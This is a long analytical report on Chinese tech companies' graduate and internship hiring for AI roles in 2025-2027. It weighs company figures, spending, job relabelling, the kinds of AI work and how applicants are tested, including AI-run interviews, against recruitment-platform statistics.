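Before the slump, the companies had grown very fast. ByteDance's workforce grew by 67% in 2020, to 100,000 people. But in July 2022, a source at the company told the Chinese news site Jiemian that its chief executive, Liang Rubo, planned to cut hiring greatly until 2023, according to TechNode's *ByteDance to reduce workforce expansion plans until 2023* (2022). Meituan aimed to recruit 10,000 people in its 2021 campus campaign. A year later, sources at Alibaba and ByteDance expected their companies to cut campus hiring sharply, Pandaily's *Chinese Tech Industry Shifts Into Lower Gear as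 Layoff Rumors Swirl* reported. At one Tencent business unit, a human resources manager quoted in *Record numbers of Chinese graduates enter worst job market in decades* wanted "a few dozen" new graduates, down from about 200 the year before.

These people all spoke anonymously, but two surveys support their accounts. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, found that six of the country's ten most valuable internet companies cut staff in 2022, according to Caixin's *China’s Internet Majors Downsize to Weather Business Headwinds* (2023). JD.com was among the four that kept growing. The recruitment platform Liepin surveyed companies in many industries and found that over 40% had reduced their graduate intake for the class of 2023, according to Sixth Tone's *China’s Fall Recruitment Signals Fewer Jobs for Upcoming Grads* (2022).

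Caixin's *Big Tech Is Changing in China, and So Are Its Hiring Plans* (2023) attributed the layoffs, hiring freezes and pay cuts to a slowing economy and the after-effects of a regulatory crackdown on the industry, and reported little sign of a recovery as of November 2023. But graduate hiring had already begun to pick up. That autumn JD.com offered 8,000 graduate jobs, Meituan more than 6,000 and Alibaba more than 3,000, according to *The Art of Hiring in Big Corporations* (Bao, Guan et al., 2023). Meituan's number was still well below its 2021 target. Baidu's total workforce kept shrinking until at least the end of 2024, when it was 21.1% below its 2021 peak, according to Caixin's *China's Tech Giants Spook a Generation of Workers With Job Cuts* (2025).

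### The AI shares of 2025 and 2026

Alibaba opened more than 3,000 internships on 27 February 2025, and nearly half were AI-related, according to 环球网's *阿里巴巴2026届春招启动 AI相关岗位占比近五成* (2025). The later figures for graduate jobs cover a separate pool, and each pool has only two data points. News reports often combine the two in a single series, so the AI share appears to climb steadily from 50% to 60% to 80%.

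| Company | Internships, 2025 | Internships, 2026 | Graduate jobs, 2025 | Graduate jobs, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Nearly 50% | Over 80% | Over 60% | 80% |
| Baidu | 87% | Over 90% | About 90% | Over 90% |

Alibaba's AI share rose by more than 30 percentage points for internships and by up to 20 for graduate jobs. Baidu's rose by a few points at most, but its number of internships grew by about two-thirds. Baidu had announced this expansion in advance. In June 2025, Fan reported that the company planned to offer 21,000 internships over three years.

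The figures may understate the increase in Alibaba's internship share. Only six parts of the company took part when the 2025 round opened, among them Alibaba Cloud and the Tongyi model lab, which had plenty of AI work. The main shopping business, the logistics company Cainiao and others were due to join later. The 2026 round covered 16 businesses from the start, including Taobao and Tmall Group. If the 2025 figure covers only the first six, the company-wide share that spring was probably below 50%.

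Alibaba Cloud can't account for much of the rise. Over 80% of its internships were already in AI in February 2025, and TechNode reported that nearly 80% of its graduate openings were in AI that August. At the mapping service Amap, AI made up about 65% of internships and nearly 80% of graduate jobs. For Alibaba as a whole to reach 80% a year later, businesses with much lower AI shares must have raised them.

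ByteDance doesn't publish an AI share, but it planned more than 5,000 graduate offers for the class of 2026, up from 4,000 the year before. Hiring for research and development grew by 23%, slightly less than total graduate hiring, so the expansion didn't favour technical staff. In March 2026, over 4,800 of its about 7,000 internships were in research and development, according to Internet Info Agency (2026), but that category includes programmers who don't work on AI.

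### Did new AI businesses need the staff?

When Alibaba launched its 2025 internships, its chief people officer, Jiang Fang, said the company was recruiting and training more people in AI and wanted to give young people room to develop. This official statement gives no reason for the increase in AI recruitment.

陈 offers a more specific explanation, linking the hiring to Alibaba's reorganisation in summer 2026. Token Foundry and Qwen Office (Qianwen Office in Chinese) recruited graduates as separate businesses in August. According to 陈, such a new division could hire on a large scale because Alibaba's managers consider building the strongest model their first priority in AI.

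The timing doesn't support this explanation for the 80%. Alibaba's internships had passed that level in March, before either business existed in its present form. Token Foundry also combined two existing teams, so some of its vacancies would probably have existed without the merger.

The number of hires needed is also a problem for this explanation. If the rest of Alibaba had hired exactly as it did for the class of 2026, the new businesses would have needed about 7,000 graduates to raise the AI share to 80%. That is as many as the whole company had wanted to hire a year earlier.

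Baidu also reorganised, setting up one department for foundation models, the general-purpose models that other products run on, and another for applied models. Sun Tianxiang, who had worked on the language model MOSS, became head of the foundation department shortly before Baidu opened its graduate recruitment, according to 财经网's *百度持续加码AI技术投入* (2026). Jia Lei runs the applied department. The article is company publicity and gives no hiring targets for either department. AI roles already made up 87% of Baidu's internships a year earlier, so a new department had little room to raise the share.

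### Spending and revenue

Company accounts are better evidence than recruitment publicity, since regulators can punish a listed company for misreporting them. Alibaba's capital spending was 50.5 billion yuan (about $7.5 billion) in the three months to September 2026, up 60% from 31.5 billion a year earlier, according to 东方财富网's *阿里巴巴：截至2026年9月30日止季度 资本支出504.77亿元* (2026). Alibaba attributed the increase mainly to expanding its computing power for AI. It also cited higher prices for chip components and the timing of purchases, so the amount of equipment it bought probably grew by less than 60%.

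Alibaba had spent even more in the previous quarter, 67.8 billion yuan (饶, 2026, *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿*). The two quarters together equal almost a third of the 380 billion yuan that Alibaba had promised to spend on AI and cloud infrastructure over three years. It made that promise in February 2025, the month it opened the internship round in which nearly half the jobs were in AI. The AI share rose over the following year, which is consistent with hiring following the investment plan. TechNode's *New Alibaba talent program lets top AI recruits choose their own teams* (2025) described the AI-heavy graduate programme at Alibaba International as part of the group's wider AI strategy.

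AI-related products earned Alibaba only 17.9 billion yuan in the September quarter, under 7% of the group's 271.5 billion. But this revenue had at least doubled in a year, adding about 9 billion yuan or more, while the whole group's revenue had grown by about 25 billion. Over the same period, revenue from Chinese e-commerce fell by 5%, according to 第一财经's *阿里最新财报* (2026). New graduates need time to train, so it makes sense for Alibaba to hire them for the businesses that are growing.

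Alibaba is also hiring for some businesses that lose money. Its AI lab and applications business, which includes the Qwen assistant and Qwen Office, lost 10.5 billion yuan in the quarter on revenue of 4.4 billion, up from a loss of 3.4 billion a year earlier. 饶 reports that the company attributes the larger loss to more investment in AI and the rising cost of running the Qwen app as people use it more.

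None of this shows how many people the spending requires. Data centres and chips absorb most of the money, and graduates cost little by comparison. If Alibaba hired 7,000 graduates at 500,000 yuan a year each, they would cost 3.5 billion yuan a year, or about 7% of one quarter's capital spending. Alibaba could have afforded thousands of graduates for other work too. The accounts are therefore good evidence of the company's priorities but weaker evidence of how many AI jobs it had to fill. Liu Dingding, the analyst whom Global Times interviewed, also treats hiring as a sign of priorities, arguing that large companies are usually the first to "vote with recruitment and investment" when a big technological opportunity appears.

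The connection between investment and jobs is clearest in chips. T-Head, Alibaba's chip-design company, presented a new AI chip in September 2026 and plans to sell it from early 2027. 陈 found that T-Head and Alibaba Cloud were advertising many chip-related jobs to the class of 2027. Data from the recruitment platform Zhaopin provides some outside support, though it doesn't cover only graduate jobs. Its count of openings for chip engineers at internet companies with more than 1,000 employees grew by 60% in the first five months of 2026, according to 中新经纬's *AI人才争夺战，百万年薪的应届生都去哪了？* (2026).

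Baidu gets a much larger share of its revenue from AI than Alibaba does. He, Tao and Lu (2026), analysts at the brokerage CMB International, reported that revenue in Baidu's general business fell 5.7% in the last quarter of 2025, to 26.1 billion yuan. Revenue from its AI-based advertising services more than doubled, to 2.7 billion, and AI cloud infrastructure brought in 5.8 billion. AI applications brought in 10.2 billion over the full year. If a quarter of that came in the last three months, and the categories don't overlap, AI provided just over 40% of the quarter's revenue. Baidu and Alibaba classify AI revenue differently, but the gap is wide enough to help explain why AI roles reached a high share of Baidu's hiring first.

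In November 2026 Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, warned that changes in countries' rules on computing power could lead the company to lower its long-term spending targets. He still expected investment to be heaviest in 2027 and the first half of 2028. If hiring follows spending, the class of 2028 should find a similar emphasis on AI.

### Is there less demand for general developers?

The AI share can also rise because companies want fewer people for other roles. Guo Tao, an angel investor, told 陈 that the market for general internet developers was close to saturated. He thought companies had little choice but to move their recruitment budgets into AI, chips and other more valuable fields. He didn't give any figures.

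Alibaba's hiring numbers fit his argument fairly well. In autumn 2023 the company wanted just over 3,000 graduates in total. In August 2025 it had 7,000 openings, up to 2,800 of them outside AI. Most of the growth was therefore in AI, and the number of other jobs may have barely changed. This comparison is rough, since the two totals may cover different parts of the company and Alibaba may have changed its definition of AI.

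ByteDance's hiring is harder to explain this way. When the company expanded research and development hiring by 23% for the class of 2026, TechNode listed three kinds of engineer in particular demand: algorithm engineers, front-end developers, who build what users see on a web page, and client-side developers, who build apps for phones and computers. The last two are the general developers whom Guo describes as plentiful. One explanation is that AI products also need them, for example to build the app for an assistant such as Doubao.

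If so, a company can count an ordinary app developer as an AI hire once the app is an AI product. The AI share could then rise even if demand for general developers stayed the same. Checking whether this happened would require each company's yearly number of openings for front-end and client-side developers across all products, which the companies' launch announcements don't include.

### Hiring before rivals do

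Guo also argues that companies hire early to secure students before their competitors can. This has some support, because the companies' recruitment moves have followed one another closely. In 2026, ByteDance announced its internships on 6 March, Baidu and Ant Group their rounds on 10 March, and Alibaba its own on 18 March. In 2025, Baidu increased the openings in its elite AIDU programme by 60%, a few months after ByteDance started a campaign for research interns and Alibaba offered new graduates faster promotion. Jiang and Feng, in *Baidu ramps up AI hiring as China faces talent crunch*, attributed these moves to growing demand for a limited number of qualified people. Baidu didn't reveal how many jobs the 60% increase represented, and elite programmes are small.

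The large companies also compete with start-ups. One job-seeker told 陈 that young AI companies and robot makers had grown so quickly that a big internet company was no longer always the most attractive choice.

This competition explains why companies recruit early better than it explains the AI share. A company that feared losing good accountants would also recruit them early. Competition explains the share only if companies fear losing AI students much more than others, or hire more AI students than they need in order to keep them from rivals. Neither Guo nor the companies offer evidence of this extra hiring.

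However, competition could make the AI share look higher at the start of the season than at the end. If companies generally post their AI jobs first, as ByteDance did with its AI product managers, and post the rest over the autumn, a percentage announced on launch day will be higher than the one for the whole season. Neither Baidu nor Alibaba has said whether its figure includes jobs it planned to post later.

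### New names for old jobs

A company can also raise its AI share by renaming existing jobs. At Alibaba, relabeling half of the non-AI graduate jobs as AI jobs would have been enough to raise the share from 60% to 80%.

There are signs that some jobs were renamed. Alibaba added seven new categories of AI position to its internships in 2026, according to CnTechPost. Taobao and Tmall Group, whose listed graduate jobs are all AI roles, could by itself have had a large effect on Alibaba's AI share. If the group had a quarter of Alibaba's openings in both years and its own AI share rose from 50% to 100%, that would have added 12.5 points to Alibaba's share. The group's actual share of openings and its 2025 AI share are unknown.

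Statistics from recruitment platforms suggest that the AI label has spread faster than AI work. Maimai, a networking site popular with technology workers, had about twelve times as many AI openings in January and February 2026 as a year earlier, according to CnTechPost. Growth was much slower on Zhaopin, where postings in the AI industry rose by 12.4% in the second quarter of 2026 and graduate openings for AI engineers rose by 31.1% in the first five months. The two sites have different customers and the figures cover different periods, but those differences can hardly explain such a large gap. Much of it is probably due to a looser definition of an AI job at Maimai or among the employers who advertise there.

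Employers have also added AI to the requirements for other jobs. *Major Tech Giants Launch Recruitment Drives Targeting Tens of Thousands* (2026) reports that more than a third of new job descriptions on Maimai in early 2026 asked for AI or large-model skills, markedly more than a year earlier. Li Chang'an, a researcher at the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing, thinks the need is real. He told 中新经纬 that as companies use AI for more purposes, they need people who can work well with AI tools, for instance by writing instructions for them and producing content, as well as people who develop the technology. On that view, a job can change enough to justify a new title even if most of its duties stay the same.

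Renaming therefore probably explains a good part of the rise at Alibaba, but not all of it. The company was also spending heavily on AI, its AI revenue was growing quickly, and several of its businesses had changed their tests to match. At Baidu, the share hardly moved between 2025 and 2026, so renaming in that period can explain very little. Any broad renaming there must have happened earlier.

Some of the new titles may be overdue. In July 2026, Taobao and Tmall Group showed new versions of its photo search and product recommendation system. Shopping sites have used machine learning for both tasks for many years, so engineers were doing this AI work long before companies advertised it as AI.

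## What is the work, and how are applicants tested?

AI-related positions for the class of 2027 cover four broad kinds of work: training and tuning models, building the computing systems and chips that models run on, turning existing models into applications and agents, and using AI tools in product, design, operations and analysis jobs. Xiaobin, a master's student in software engineering and one of the five job-seekers in 投中网's *大厂校招狂卷AI，应届生懵了* (2026), said employers count both developing AI and using it as "AI jobs", but that the two are on completely different levels in recruitment.

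### Training and tuning models

After pre-training a language model on a huge body of text, developers tune it with examples of good answers and with reinforcement learning. A new hire might prepare data, try a change on a small model before the company pays for a full training run, or build tests that compare successive versions of the model.

ByteDance's Seed team planned to hire about 100 people worldwide from the class of 2027, according to *字节Seed启动大模型校招,全球招募100位2027届AI人才* (心月, 2026). It wanted applicants who had already done notable work in some area of large models. One recruit less than a year out of university had worked on the pre-training architecture of Seedance 2.0, ByteDance's video-generation model, and an intern who had not yet graduated had used reinforcement learning to improve the Seed2.0 language model. ByteDance presumably picked its best examples. A hundred people is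 about 2% of the more than 5,000 graduate offers ByteDance planned for the class of 2026, so very few graduate recruits will work on its main models.

Other teams train models for narrower purposes. ByteDance's Applied Machine Learning team, which was also recruiting for 2027, works on large pre-trained models and on search, recommendation and advertising.

AI trainers and data labellers do less specialised work, such as writing and marking the examples that models learn from. Zhaopin counted 30.3% more openings for them in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, according to 凤凰网科技's *智联：上半年AI行业招聘企业数同比增24.8% 职位数同比增10.6%* (2026). Chinese language and literature was one of the ten most common degrees among applicants for labelling jobs.

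### Infrastructure and chips

Training a large model takes many machines at once. Infrastructure engineers divide the work among the machines, keep them from waiting for one another and recover from breakdowns. They also make the finished model answer quickly and cheaply. ByteDance's Data AML team does this work for the systems that recommend videos and place advertisements on Douyin and the news app Jinri Toutiao.

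A newer kind of infrastructure job is building the systems that AI agents run on. The team behind Volcano Ark, ByteDance's platform for selling AI models to other companies, wanted 2027 graduates for this work. The team's work includes starting and stopping agents, allocating computing resources to them and recording what they do so that engineers can trace faults. An agent that works for an hour and uses several other programs can fail in more ways than a chatbot answering one question.

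Chip companies such as Alibaba's T-Head need people to design circuits, check the designs before manufacture and write the software that lets models run on the chip. Students can't easily switch to this kind of work late in their degree. Daze, another master's student whom 投中网 interviewed, considered infrastructure jobs but decided he knew too little C++ and systems programming and had no time to catch up.

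### Applications and agents

Many of the new job titles are in this group. In 2026 ByteDance advertised AI full-stack engineer and AI agent developer jobs to graduates for the first time, according to 陈. Tencent added jobs for AI full-stack engineers and AI application engineers, 北京日报 reported. A full-stack engineer builds both the screens that people use and the programs behind them. An AI full-stack engineer also connects a model to a company's data and software, and checks that the model's answers are good enough to use.

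ByteDance's listing for an engineer on its purchasing systems, for example, describes a job giving agents abilities such as "planning, tool use, memory, and multi-step reasoning" and turning them into "reliable, production-grade features that solve real procurement problems". If an office needed 30 laptops, such an agent might work out the steps (planning), look up suppliers' prices in a database (tool use), keep track of the office's budget (memory) and weigh price against delivery time (reasoning). The engineer also has to make the agent reliable, since a mistake could lead to a wrong order.

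The minimum requirements are a bachelor's degree in computer science, software engineering or a related field, and proficiency in Go, Java or Python, which are fairly ordinary for a programming job. Applicants may need much more to stand out. For another agent job, ByteDance prefers an "AI product Builder", meaning a core contributor to an AI product for real users, who should be able to explain the product's technical choices, how many people used it and how it changed over time.

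Some of the new titles cover familiar software work. ByteDance's listing for an *AI Full-Stack Engineer Graduate* in Dubai has "Frontend" in brackets after the title, so the work is probably mostly on user interfaces. The team builds internal systems for purchasing, business travel and workplace services. Large companies needed such systems long before language models, but the team is now redesigning them around AI.

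### Product, design and operations

People in these jobs decide what an AI product should do, design how it looks, attract users or study how they behave. They don't normally train models.

For one AI product job, ByteDance lists the degrees it prefers but adds that "strong hands-on AI experience from non-CS backgrounds is equally welcome". It wants applicants who think clearly, communicate well and follow developments in language models and agents. It prefers those who have done an internship or project in AI products and know tools such as Claude Code and Cursor, which write software, and Coze, ByteDance's own tool for building agents. It also prefers applicants who have built agents or AI applications and have "demos or a portfolio" to show.

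In practice, applicants from other backgrounds may need internships to be hired. Xiaolu, the job-seeker who failed every first screening for AI jobs in 2025, had studied psychology and done one AI product internship. She later learned that successful applicants had done two or three at large companies or leading start-ups. Xiaobin, by contrast, knows several people who are doing well as AI product staff although their first degrees had nothing to do with AI. Both accounts suggest that experience matters more than degree subject.

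Designers can prove their skills with a portfolio. Peng Xiaomeng, a master's student at the Beijing Institute of Graphic Communication, included AI-generated videos in hers, and an interviewer at a Beijing technology company asked how she had planned and made them, according to 北京日报's *2027届大学生就业实践成硬通货* (2026). She had learned to use AI alongside animation theory and handmade materials, and she thinks judgement and taste will stay useful longer than any particular tool.

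Jobs in safety, compliance and ethics are harder to find in the launch reports. Huawei listed jobs in AI security and privacy, but the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so the title alone doesn't show whether the work is protecting systems from attackers or preventing models from causing harm. The investor Guo Tao told 陈 that he expected demand to grow for people with backgrounds in philosophy and law, to work on models' values, compliance and responsibility for agents' actions. He didn't name any employer advertising such jobs.

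Researchers at Liepin and Tsinghua University found that ethics and safety skills had long been among the three most sought-after of seven types of AI skill, according to 智东西's *AI智能体人才需求增速40%，中高层人才需求集中爆发！猎聘、清华联手发AI报告* (2026). Employers may want these skills mainly from people whose main work is something else, which would explain why so few graduate job titles mention them.

### Which kind of job is most common?

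Two reports from the recruitment platform 51job seem to contradict each other. In August 2026, 51job ranked AI application developers first, at 53.9% of openings (Du, 2026, *AI talent demand surges as top algorithm roles earn 27,000 yuan ($4,015)*). In November, it found that algorithm engineers made up over half of AI jobs (第一财经日报, 2026, *AI热招岗位平均月薪3.4万元*).

The two percentages cover different jobs. The August report was about hiring from the class of 2027, while the November one covered current AI postings in general, including those for experienced people. For example, if graduate jobs were 20% of all AI openings, algorithm engineers could make up 20% of the graduate jobs and still be half of the total, as long as they made up 57.5% of the openings for experienced people.

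The August figure of 53.9% may not be a share of jobs. 51job based that report on questionnaires from 6,352 companies and 18,792 individuals, and nearly 30% of the companies were recruiting AI staff on campus. Du describes the figure as a share of openings, but employers answering surveys of this kind can often select several roles they want to fill. If they could here, the figure means that 53.9% of the companies recruiting AI staff on campus, or about 1,000, wanted application developers. Many of the same companies could also have wanted algorithm engineers, and each company would count equally, however many developers it was hiring.

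Data from Maimai and Liepin complicate the picture further.

| Platform and date (2026) | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 51job, August | Survey on hiring from the class of 2027 | Application developers first, at 53.9% |
| 51job, November | Current AI postings, not only for graduates | Algorithm engineers over 50% |
| Maimai, July | New campus postings of all kinds, January to May | Large-model algorithm jobs the most common type |
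| Liepin and Tsinghua, June | AI skills in demand, not only from graduates | Basic algorithms and models about 20%, down from about 50% in 2022 |

*脉脉发布校招数据* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reported that algorithm jobs came first in Maimai's ranking of student jobs. This may be partly because Maimai lists back-end, front-end and full-stack developers separately. All three were in the top ten, and together they could outnumber the algorithm jobs, although many of these developers may not work on AI.

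Liepin's result is lower than 51job's November figure partly because Liepin counts skills instead of job titles. An algorithm engineer may not work on basic algorithms. Taobao and Tmall Group, for example, was hiring "AI application algorithm engineers", and Xiaobin was applying for algorithm jobs in agents. Building applications is therefore probably the most common AI work for new graduates, even though many of them will have the title "algorithm engineer".

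In Zhaopin's figures for the first half of 2026, demand grew fastest for agent developers, up 244% from a year earlier, and AI product managers, for whom openings rose by 87.7%. These figures aren't limited to graduates, and the growth for agent developers probably started from a low base because the field was new.

### Why companies ask for "AI+X"

Alibaba uses the label "AI+X" for people who combine AI skills with knowledge of a particular product or field (the X). Recruiters at several companies told 经济参考报 that the hardest people to find are those who understand a business well enough to make AI useful in it.

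Using AI in manufacturing requires knowledge of both the models and the production process. In 光明日报's *AI浪潮下，毕业生如何锻造就业竞争力* (2026), Li Yang, who studies industry at a research institute in Qingdao, says factories want people who can use AI in production, but computing graduates don't understand the manufacturing process and engineering graduates can't adjust the models.

At Luoyang Institute of Science and Technology, students learn to combine machine learning with engineering knowledge by predicting when machine bearings will fail. They measure a bearing's vibrations, use their knowledge of how bearings wear out to pick the signals that indicate a fault, and train a model to recognise them. Someone who knew only machine learning could also train a model, but might choose signals unrelated to wear.

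Knowing a field also helps people build something that others will use. Zhang Xinyang, who has a doctorate in environmental science from Sun Yat-sen University, once spent a night walking along a river with his team to find out where pollution was coming from. He later helped build a system that predicts water quality and traces pollution to its source. The team turned the system's complicated results into simple warnings because new staff needed to use it straight away.

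A company could instead put an AI specialist and a field specialist on the same team. Huang Qifan, an adviser to the think tank China Finance 40 Forum, argues that the worst outcome for an AI project is to have all the right people but no common language. He recommends organising people around shared tasks. Even on such a team, someone who knows a little of both subjects can explain each side's problems to the other.

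Knowledge of a business, the X in AI+X, is often harder for students to acquire than AI skills. Universities teach programming and machine learning, but people learn how an online shop or a delivery network runs mainly by working in one. Internships are therefore more valuable when employers ask for AI+X.

### Degrees, universities and experience

Maimai examined which words employers used most often in campus job advertisements. For technical jobs, experience with AI technology and software frameworks, a master's or doctorate, project experience and open-source work all appeared much more often than "985/211" or "Double First-Class", the names of state programmes that support selected universities. For other jobs, "bachelor's degree" was the most common term, followed by qualities such as communication skills and a sense of responsibility. Internship experience came eighth.

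The name of a university may still matter. Maimai counted what employers wrote in their advertisements, and a recruiter can favour certain universities without saying so. Nowcoder (牛客), a job-preparation site for technology students, concluded in its survey report, *2026春季校园招聘白皮书*, that demand was concentrating on people with higher degrees and from leading universities.

Frida, the literature student from Henan, found that large internet companies were more flexible than leading firms in smaller cities. A bus maker in her home province rejected her the day after she applied. In her view, the internet companies weigh education against experience, so a student from a less prestigious university can get past the first screening with closely related internships.

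51job's November report found that more than 40% of AI jobs asked for a master's degree or higher, and that nearly 40% of applicants for AI jobs had one. 第一财经日报 gives the first figure in a sentence about highly paid AI jobs, so it may not apply to all AI jobs. If it does, a bachelor's degree meets the stated degree requirement for more than half of them, though those jobs may also ask for years of work experience.

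Recruiters at job fairs that autumn told 央视网 (*新产业催生更多新岗位*, 2026) that they looked for a sound grasp of theory, internships on real engineering projects, the ability to work across fields and learn independently, and skill with AI tools. Internships are the hardest of these to get at short notice. Xiaobin, for example, had worked on agents at a large company and wanted to move into robotics, where he expected less competition. But robotics employers wanted internships in their own field, and by August he had no time to do one before applying.

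### Alibaba's coding task

In an ordinary written test for programmers, applicants solve short problems alone. Alibaba businesses including Alibaba Cloud, the Qwen division and Cainiao have added a task in which applicants develop a small project in a restricted environment and may use AI tools. 北京日报 reports that employers care more about how applicants use AI to break down the requirements, find faults and improve the result than about the final code.

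Marking only the final code would make little sense if the AI tool could write most of it. A weak applicant might accept the tool's first answer, while a better one would notice, for example, that it fails when a user enters an impossible date, and have the tool correct it. The restricted environment may also make the test fairer because applicants cannot pay for better tools.

The task fits a change Xiaobin noticed in job requirements. He thinks writing Python or C++ by hand has become less important for many algorithm jobs because AI has become so good at programming. But some AI jobs still require it, and a lack of C++ was one of the things that kept Daze out of infrastructure. Students therefore have to prepare for both kinds of test. Dangdang, a computer science student in Shanghai, practised algorithms and data structures throughout university but found they were no longer enough.

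### Meituan's assessment and ordinary interviews

The two parts of Meituan's AI assessment, knowledge and practical skill, match a distinction students draw between "understanding AI" and "using AI". Dangdang defines understanding AI as knowing how models work and being able to improve them, and using it as working faster with AI tools. Frida puts herself in the "using AI" group. When an agent gets stuck, she rewrites her instructions or changes the material, but she doesn't know what went wrong inside it.

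An employer can't easily tell the difference by reading a CV. Frida thinks that mentioning AI more often might get an applicant past automated screening, but that an interviewer would soon find them out. When she applied to the online retailer Pinduoduo for a job making videos with AI, the interviewer asked which models she used, how she worked with them step by step, what she did when a result failed and how the product could be better.

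Technical interviews go further. Daze had to answer questions about a project that used retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches documents for relevant passages and gives them to a language model to base its answer on. The interviewer asked how he had divided up the documents and why. A passage that is too short can lose its context, while one that is too long can bury the answer in irrelevant text. The interviewer then asked how he had checked that the search found the right passages, and how his method compared with others. Daze couldn't answer all the questions. He had built the system in a university laboratory and had never dealt with the problems that appear once people start using a product.

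Afterwards he removed from his CV the projects he couldn't explain in depth. In his technical interviews, nobody asked how many AI tools he used.

Of the 808 employers that Nowcoder surveyed, 38.0% said they lacked effective ways to assess AI talent. They didn't know what to test, how to test it or how to make sure the results were accurate. Nowcoder sells testing software to employers, so it benefits from drawing attention to this problem. But the spread of home-made assessments and long project interviews suggests that no standard method exists yet.

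### JD.com's AI interviews

JD.com's new interviews use AI to assess applicants but don't necessarily test whether applicants can use AI. Graduates who pass the CV screening take an assessment. For some jobs, those who pass then have an AI interview or an online written test. 北京日报 lists an offer as the next step, though its outline may leave out later interviews with staff.

AI interviews appeal to employers mainly because they are fast. A system can conduct far more interviews in a day than a person can, which saves money and reduces recruiters' work in the busiest months. Supporters also argue that it treats applicants more consistently, because it asks standard questions and doesn't depend on an interviewer's mood. But consistent assessments can still be inaccurate, and a system that marks people down for an irrelevant reason will do so in every interview.

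Applicants complain mostly about the lack of conversation. Wang Hanming, a student at Beijing Technology and Business University, had two AI interviews with banks that autumn. He was less nervous than he would have been with a person, but he felt he was talking to himself, and he could not add anything when the countdown ended. Other graduates said they could not ask about benefits, prospects or what the job involved. These complaints aren't specifically about JD.com, and a later interview with a person would solve part of the problem.

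AI interviews may also reward practice. Beijing Information Science and Technology University has a booth where students can rehearse from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m., and Peking University offers mock interviews for internet, finance and civil service jobs. The Beijing Institute of Technology's practice system scores students on how fast they speak, whether they answer the question, how well they suit the job and whether they are dressed appropriately. If employers' systems use similar criteria, students with access to such training could raise their scores without becoming better at the job.

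## Are there more jobs for graduates, or only different ones?

Graduates had slightly more positions to apply for in early 2026 than a year before, but fewer outside AI. The best evidence comes from Maimai, a networking and recruitment site, where employers posted 3.56% more new campus positions from January to May 2026 than in the same months of 2025, 凤凰网科技 reported. AI-related positions increased by 47.30%, and their share of the total rose from 26.41% to 37.56%.

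Positions outside AI fell by about 12% from 2025 to 2026. Maimai's published results don't include this figure, but it can be calculated from them. These positions made up 73.59% of the total in 2025 and 62.44% in 2026, and the total grew by 3.56%. Their number in 2026 was therefore 1.0356 × 0.6244 ÷ 0.7359, or about 0.879, times the 2025 number.

The table shows the same calculation for an imaginary pool of 10,000 positions.

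| Campus positions | January–May 2025 | January–May 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-related | 2,641 | 3,890 | +1,249 (+47%) |
| Other | 7,359 | 6,466 | −893 (−12%) |
| All | 10,000 | 10,356 | +356 (+3.6%) |

The calculation works only if both shares cover the same months. 凤凰网科技 labels the 26.41% only as "2025", but it must also be for January to May. The two shares and the growth in the total imply that AI positions grew by 47.28%, almost exactly Maimai's own figure.

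Some of the 893 lost positions may still exist but now be counted as AI jobs, since China Daily's *AI-related hiring rises as roles expand* (2026) describes the AI share as the proportion of campus vacancies that require AI-related capabilities. If employers had only added AI skills to the requirements for 893 existing jobs, non-AI work would not really have shrunk, and AI positions would have grown by only 13.5%.

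The 3.56% doesn't have this problem, because moving a job from one category to the other doesn't change the total. It is therefore safer to conclude that graduate openings on Maimai grew slightly than that one in eight non-AI jobs disappeared. The totals also don't show whether employers wanted fewer people for non-AI work because of AI, a weak economy or something else.

### Who uses Maimai

Maimai has 120 million users in mainland China (Ma, *AI skills required for 4 out of 10 graduate jobs in China*, 2026), but its student users are not typical. At the C9, a group of nine leading universities, 76% of students taking AI-related degrees are active on the site (紫牛新闻, *脉脉发布最新校招数据*, 2026). Of its student users from universities in the state's 985 and 211 programmes, 62% are master's or doctoral students. An employer looking for AI researchers therefore has good reason to advertise there, but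 a factory hiring from a vocational college probably uses another site.

The AI share also varies by city. It was 49.5% in Beijing, 43.1% in Hangzhou, 42.6% in Shenzhen and 39.0% in Shanghai. All four are above the overall 37.56%, so the average for the rest of the country must be below that figure.

The 12% fall covers January to May, which includes the spring round and the start of internship recruitment. The reports on Maimai's data don't say whether it counts internships. The main autumn round for the class of 2027 came later, so the fall describes the market just before these students began applying for permanent jobs.

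That same spring, a careers adviser at one of eastern China's top five universities told Caixin's *In Depth* (2026) that overall hiring and average pay were worse than in 2024 and 2025, and that humanities students from less competitive universities were finding it exceptionally hard to get jobs. This is only one adviser's view, but it suggests that the small increase in Maimai's data was not general.

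Boss Zhipin, another large recruitment platform, had 10.9% more active postings for software engineers in the first four months of 2026 than a year earlier, according to Caixin's *Recruitment Data Suggests AI Has Yet to Hurt Hiring of Coders* (2026). This is consistent with the fall in non-AI campus positions, because the figure includes jobs for experienced engineers and may include AI jobs.

### Zhaopin's figures

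Zhaopin's growth figures cover several different pools.

| What Zhaopin counted | Period in 2026 | Growth from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Positions in the AI industry | January–June | 10.6% |
| Positions in the AI industry | April–June | 12.4% |
| Demand for AI engineers | April–June | 21.8% |
| Graduate positions for AI engineers | January–May | 31.1% |
| Graduate positions for data engineers | January–May | 28.3% |
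| Graduate positions for chip engineers | January–May | 11.1% |
| Postings related to AI agents | Three weeks after Spring Festival | 455% |

The second-quarter figures come from Global Times, and the three graduate figures come from 中新经纬. Personnel, sales and product jobs were among the 15 most common types in the AI industry, according to a summary of the half-year report by the trading site Webull.

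Those job types show that "AI industry" here includes recruiters and salespeople at AI companies, but presumably not AI engineers at car makers. Counts of AI engineers include the car makers' engineers and leave out the recruiters and salespeople. The definition matters because high-end equipment and intelligent manufacturing accounted for 21% of campus demand for AI engineers on Zhaopin, according to China Daily.

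The fairest comparison with Maimai's 47.30% is Zhaopin's 31.1%, which also covers graduates and the same five months. Zhaopin's figure is much lower, but it counted one occupation, while Maimai counted every AI-related position. The figures could both be right if product and design jobs were adding AI to their descriptions faster than companies were adding engineers.

According to the half-year report, the number of companies recruiting in the AI industry rose by 24.8%, more than twice as fast as the number of positions, so positions per company fell by about 11% from a year earlier. Many of the newcomers may have been small firms hiring a few people each. A graduate who looked only at the largest employers would have missed much of the growth.

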